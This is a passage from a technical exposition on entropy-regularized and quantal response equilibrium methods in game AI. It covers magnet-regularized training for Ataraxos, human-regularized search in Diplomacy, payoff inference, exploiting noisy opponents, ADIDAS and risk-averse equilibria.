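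Ataraxos keeps its magnet fixed and raises λ during training. The magnet is a policy that chooses a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece. The penalty for departing from it has weight 0.05/n^0.3 in training iteration n, so the weight fell from 0.05 to 0.002 over about 42,000 iterations. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, λ is the reciprocal of this weight, and it rose from 20 to about 490. At that final λ, if the magnet gives two moves equal probability and one is the best move, the logit rule makes the other about 130 times less likely when its expected result is 0.01 lower.

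Lowering the weight too slowly left the program underdeveloped. Lowering it too fast brought quick gains, but then the program became predictable, stopped learning well and was often easy to exploit.

Ataraxos uses both definitions of noisy choice. When it arranges its 40 pieces before play, the entropy bonus covers all remaining placements, as in the definition with noise over complete plans. During play, the penalty covers only the current move, as in agent QRE. No theorem shows that this combination converges to either kind of equilibrium.

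Before each move, Ataraxos also estimates the values of its options by simulation and performs one more step of magnetic mirror descent. The table shows the effect on its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength.

| Choice of move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 2095 |
| With search, as in the match | 2218 |
| Search without the pull towards the magnet | 2174 |
| Search without the pull towards the network's strategy | 1733 |

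Without the pull towards the network's strategy, the search nearly always picks the move that looks best in simulations where the opponent plays like Ataraxos, and those moves often fail against opponents who play differently.

The match provides some evidence that Ataraxos is hard to exploit. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had 20 games over three weeks to look for a weakness. But winning records don't measure the distance to an equilibrium. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) describe a program for a real-time strategy game with hidden information, which they trained with plain policy-gradient self-play on wins and losses. It beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

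Sokota and colleagues also used the Ataraxos techniques for Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, and for *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third. The resulting programs beat the previous best in both games. The convergence theorem for two-player zero-sum games covers neither game, so the case for entropy in them is purely empirical.

### Human play as the magnet in Diplomacy

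Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move at the same time and need each other's support. Its no-press version allows no communication. A program that learns this version by self-play may settle on conventions that other players don't follow. DORA, a program trained without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version, but *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that in the full game it plays poorly with agents other than itself.

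*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) makes human play the magnet. A network first learns to imitate people's moves. The program then searches for better moves while paying a penalty for departing from the imitation, so its target is

π(a) ∝ h(a) exp(u(a)/w),

where h(a) is the probability that the imitation network gives to action a, and w is the weight of the penalty. (The paper calls this weight λ, but it corresponds to 1/λ here.)

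The paper tests how well the program predicts human moves in 226 games, and how it scores in 700 games against the imitation network. With w = 0.1, the program predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation network and scored much higher. With w = 0.001, it was stronger and more human-like than search without a penalty.

The magnet helps select the equilibrium, just as the starting point did in the stag hunt. In Diplomacy, the starting point comes from human data because a uniform start would ignore the conventions that people share. This approach deliberately abandons the principal branch. It also needs a large record of human games, and with seven players the search is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of this kind.

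The 2022 paper extended the approach from search to all of self-play training. Two of its agents ranked first and third in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants.

### Learning payoffs from observed play

An analyst may know how people play a game without knowing their payoffs. *What game are we playing?* estimates the payoffs by making a QRE solver part of a neural network. The earlier layers convert observable features of a situation into payoffs, and the solver computes the equilibrium. Training adjusts the payoffs so that the equilibrium matches what people did.

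The adjustment requires the derivative of the equilibrium with respect to each payoff. In the zero-sum version of the earlier matching pennies game, where column loses whatever row wins, column plays L 19.1 per cent of the time at λ = 1. If the payoff of 4 rises to 4.1, this falls to about 18.5 per cent. So if people actually played L 25 per cent of the time, the program would lower its estimate of that payoff. Finding these derivatives requires solving one more system of linear equations, like those in the solver's Newton steps.

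Nash equilibrium is a poor basis for this method because a small change in payoffs may leave the equilibrium unchanged or make it jump. The unique logit QRE of a two-player zero-sum game changes smoothly with the payoffs.

Observed play alone can't identify the payoffs. A two-by-two game provides two frequencies, which can't determine four payoffs, and doubling every payoff has the same effect on play as doubling λ. The method therefore assumes that the payoffs depend on only a few parameters. Any error in the logit model also affects the estimated payoffs. In the centipede game, for example, the method would have to distort the payoffs to explain why people so rarely take at the first move. In follow-up work, Ling and colleagues report solvers that are several orders of magnitude faster, but they leave games that are not zero-sum for future research.

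### Exploiting noisy opponents

A program that expects its opponent to make mistakes can win more than one that plays a Nash strategy. The best approach is to commit to the strategy that earns the most when the opponent plays a logit response to it, but finding that strategy is NP-hard in extensive-form games. Milec and colleagues compared substitutes that are easier to compute.

The obvious substitute is an equilibrium in which the program gives an exact best reply to a logit player. This can miss profitable strategies. Suppose a program chooses X or Y and its opponent chooses A or B in a zero-sum game. X earns the program −2 against A and 8 against B, while Y earns −2.2 and −2.5. Y is worse against both A and B, so the program plays X in this equilibrium. At λ = 1 the opponent then almost never plays B, and the program earns −2.00. If the program committed to playing Y 85 per cent of the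 time, the opponent would lose much less by playing B instead of A. It would play B 22 per cent of the time, and the program would earn −1.89.

Milec and colleagues propose a method that trains the program against an opponent who sometimes gives a logit response and sometimes an exact best reply. They adjust the proportion of the two to earn as much as possible from logit players. The largest game they tested was Goofspiel 7, a bidding card game with almost 100 million possible histories. The table shows how much more than the value of the game each strategy earned against a logit player, and how much less than that value it would earn against a perfect opponent.

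| Strategy | Gain against a logit player | Loss against a perfect opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Nash, from CFR | 1.191 | 0.115 |
| Best reply in equilibrium with a logit player | 2.357 | 4.045 |
| Trained against both kinds of response | 2.412 | 3.849 |

The new method gained twice as much as the Nash strategy but risked much larger losses. Searching directly for the best commitment earned more in small games but could not handle a game this large. The opponents were simulated logit players with a known λ, so the tests don't show how much the method would win from people, whose λ varies between games and who may not follow the logit rule.

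### Following the path by sampling

Outside two-player zero-sum games, entropy regularization guarantees that learning converges only if λ is small. Gemp and colleagues nevertheless designed an algorithm, ADIDAS, to follow the principal branch in games with large payoff tables (*Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*, 2021). It starts from uniform play and gradually lowers the weight on entropy.

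At each weight on the entropy bonus, the algorithm reduces the average amount that players could gain by deviating, counting the bonus as part of their payoff. For a player with strategy x and logit response r, this gain equals KL(x, r)/λ, so it is zero for every player only at a logit QRE. The algorithm uses a sample of the payoff table to estimate how to reduce the average gain.

The largest test of ADIDAS was a seven-player game derived from Diplomacy, with 21 actions per player and 1.8 billion outcomes. ADIDAS approximated the game's unique Nash equilibrium. The paper reports that the methods in Gambit and regret-based methods began to fail on smaller games.

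However, sampling biases the gradient estimates, so the algorithm isn't guaranteed to follow the curve or reach a Nash equilibrium. It also can't follow turns like those in the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, because it only ever lowers the weight on entropy. It would have to jump to another part of the curve, and in a game with several equilibria it could end at the wrong one. The Diplomacy test couldn't reveal this problem because that game had only one equilibrium.

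### Adding risk aversion

Another approach changes the equilibrium concept until it becomes easy to compute. In risk-sensitive QRE, players make noisy choices and also dislike uncertainty about what others will do. In one version, a player values an uncertain payoff u at

−(1/τ) log E[exp(−τu)],

where E is the average over the opponents' actions and a higher τ means more risk aversion. Suppose the other stag hunter chooses stag 90 per cent of the time. Stag is then worth 3.6 on average, but only 2.15 to a hunter with τ = 1, who would prefer the certain 3 from hare.

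*Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024) shows that risk-averse quantal response equilibria can be computed efficiently in matrix games and finite-horizon Markov games with any payoffs, provided players are sufficiently risk-averse and their choices sufficiently noisy. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) extends the result to two-player infinite-horizon games, if players also discount future payoffs heavily enough.

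*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) covers games with very many states, provided that rewards and movements between states are linear in known features. It bounds the total amount players could gain by deviating, summed over all episodes. Apart from approximation errors, this total grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, so the average per episode goes to zero.

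The claim that the equilibrium is unique by construction is too strong. In the stag hunt with λ = 10 and risk aversion τ = 1, one equilibrium is close to both players choosing stag and another is close to both choosing hare. At τ = 3, only the equilibrium near hare remains. Risk aversion makes the prediction unique here by removing the outcome that both hunters prefer. For any fixed τ, both equilibria exist once λ is large enough, so uniqueness can't be guaranteed as λ goes to infinity.

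Gonzales and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiments. In a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid, the most risk-averse programs settled on hare and earned about 20 as a team, while less risk-averse ones settled on stag and earned about 60. But when their partner began to act erratically, the programs that hunted stag lost a lot and those that hunted hare lost little.

In the game Overcooked, two cooks prepare soup together. When a partner took a fixed action 30 per cent of the time, moderately risk-averse programs kept 60 to 80 per cent of their reward, while programs trained on Nash equilibria or on QRE without risk aversion kept less than 40 per cent. Programs trained on ordinary QRE also did about as well with unfamiliar partners as those trained on Nash equilibria, so noise by itself did not make them more robust.
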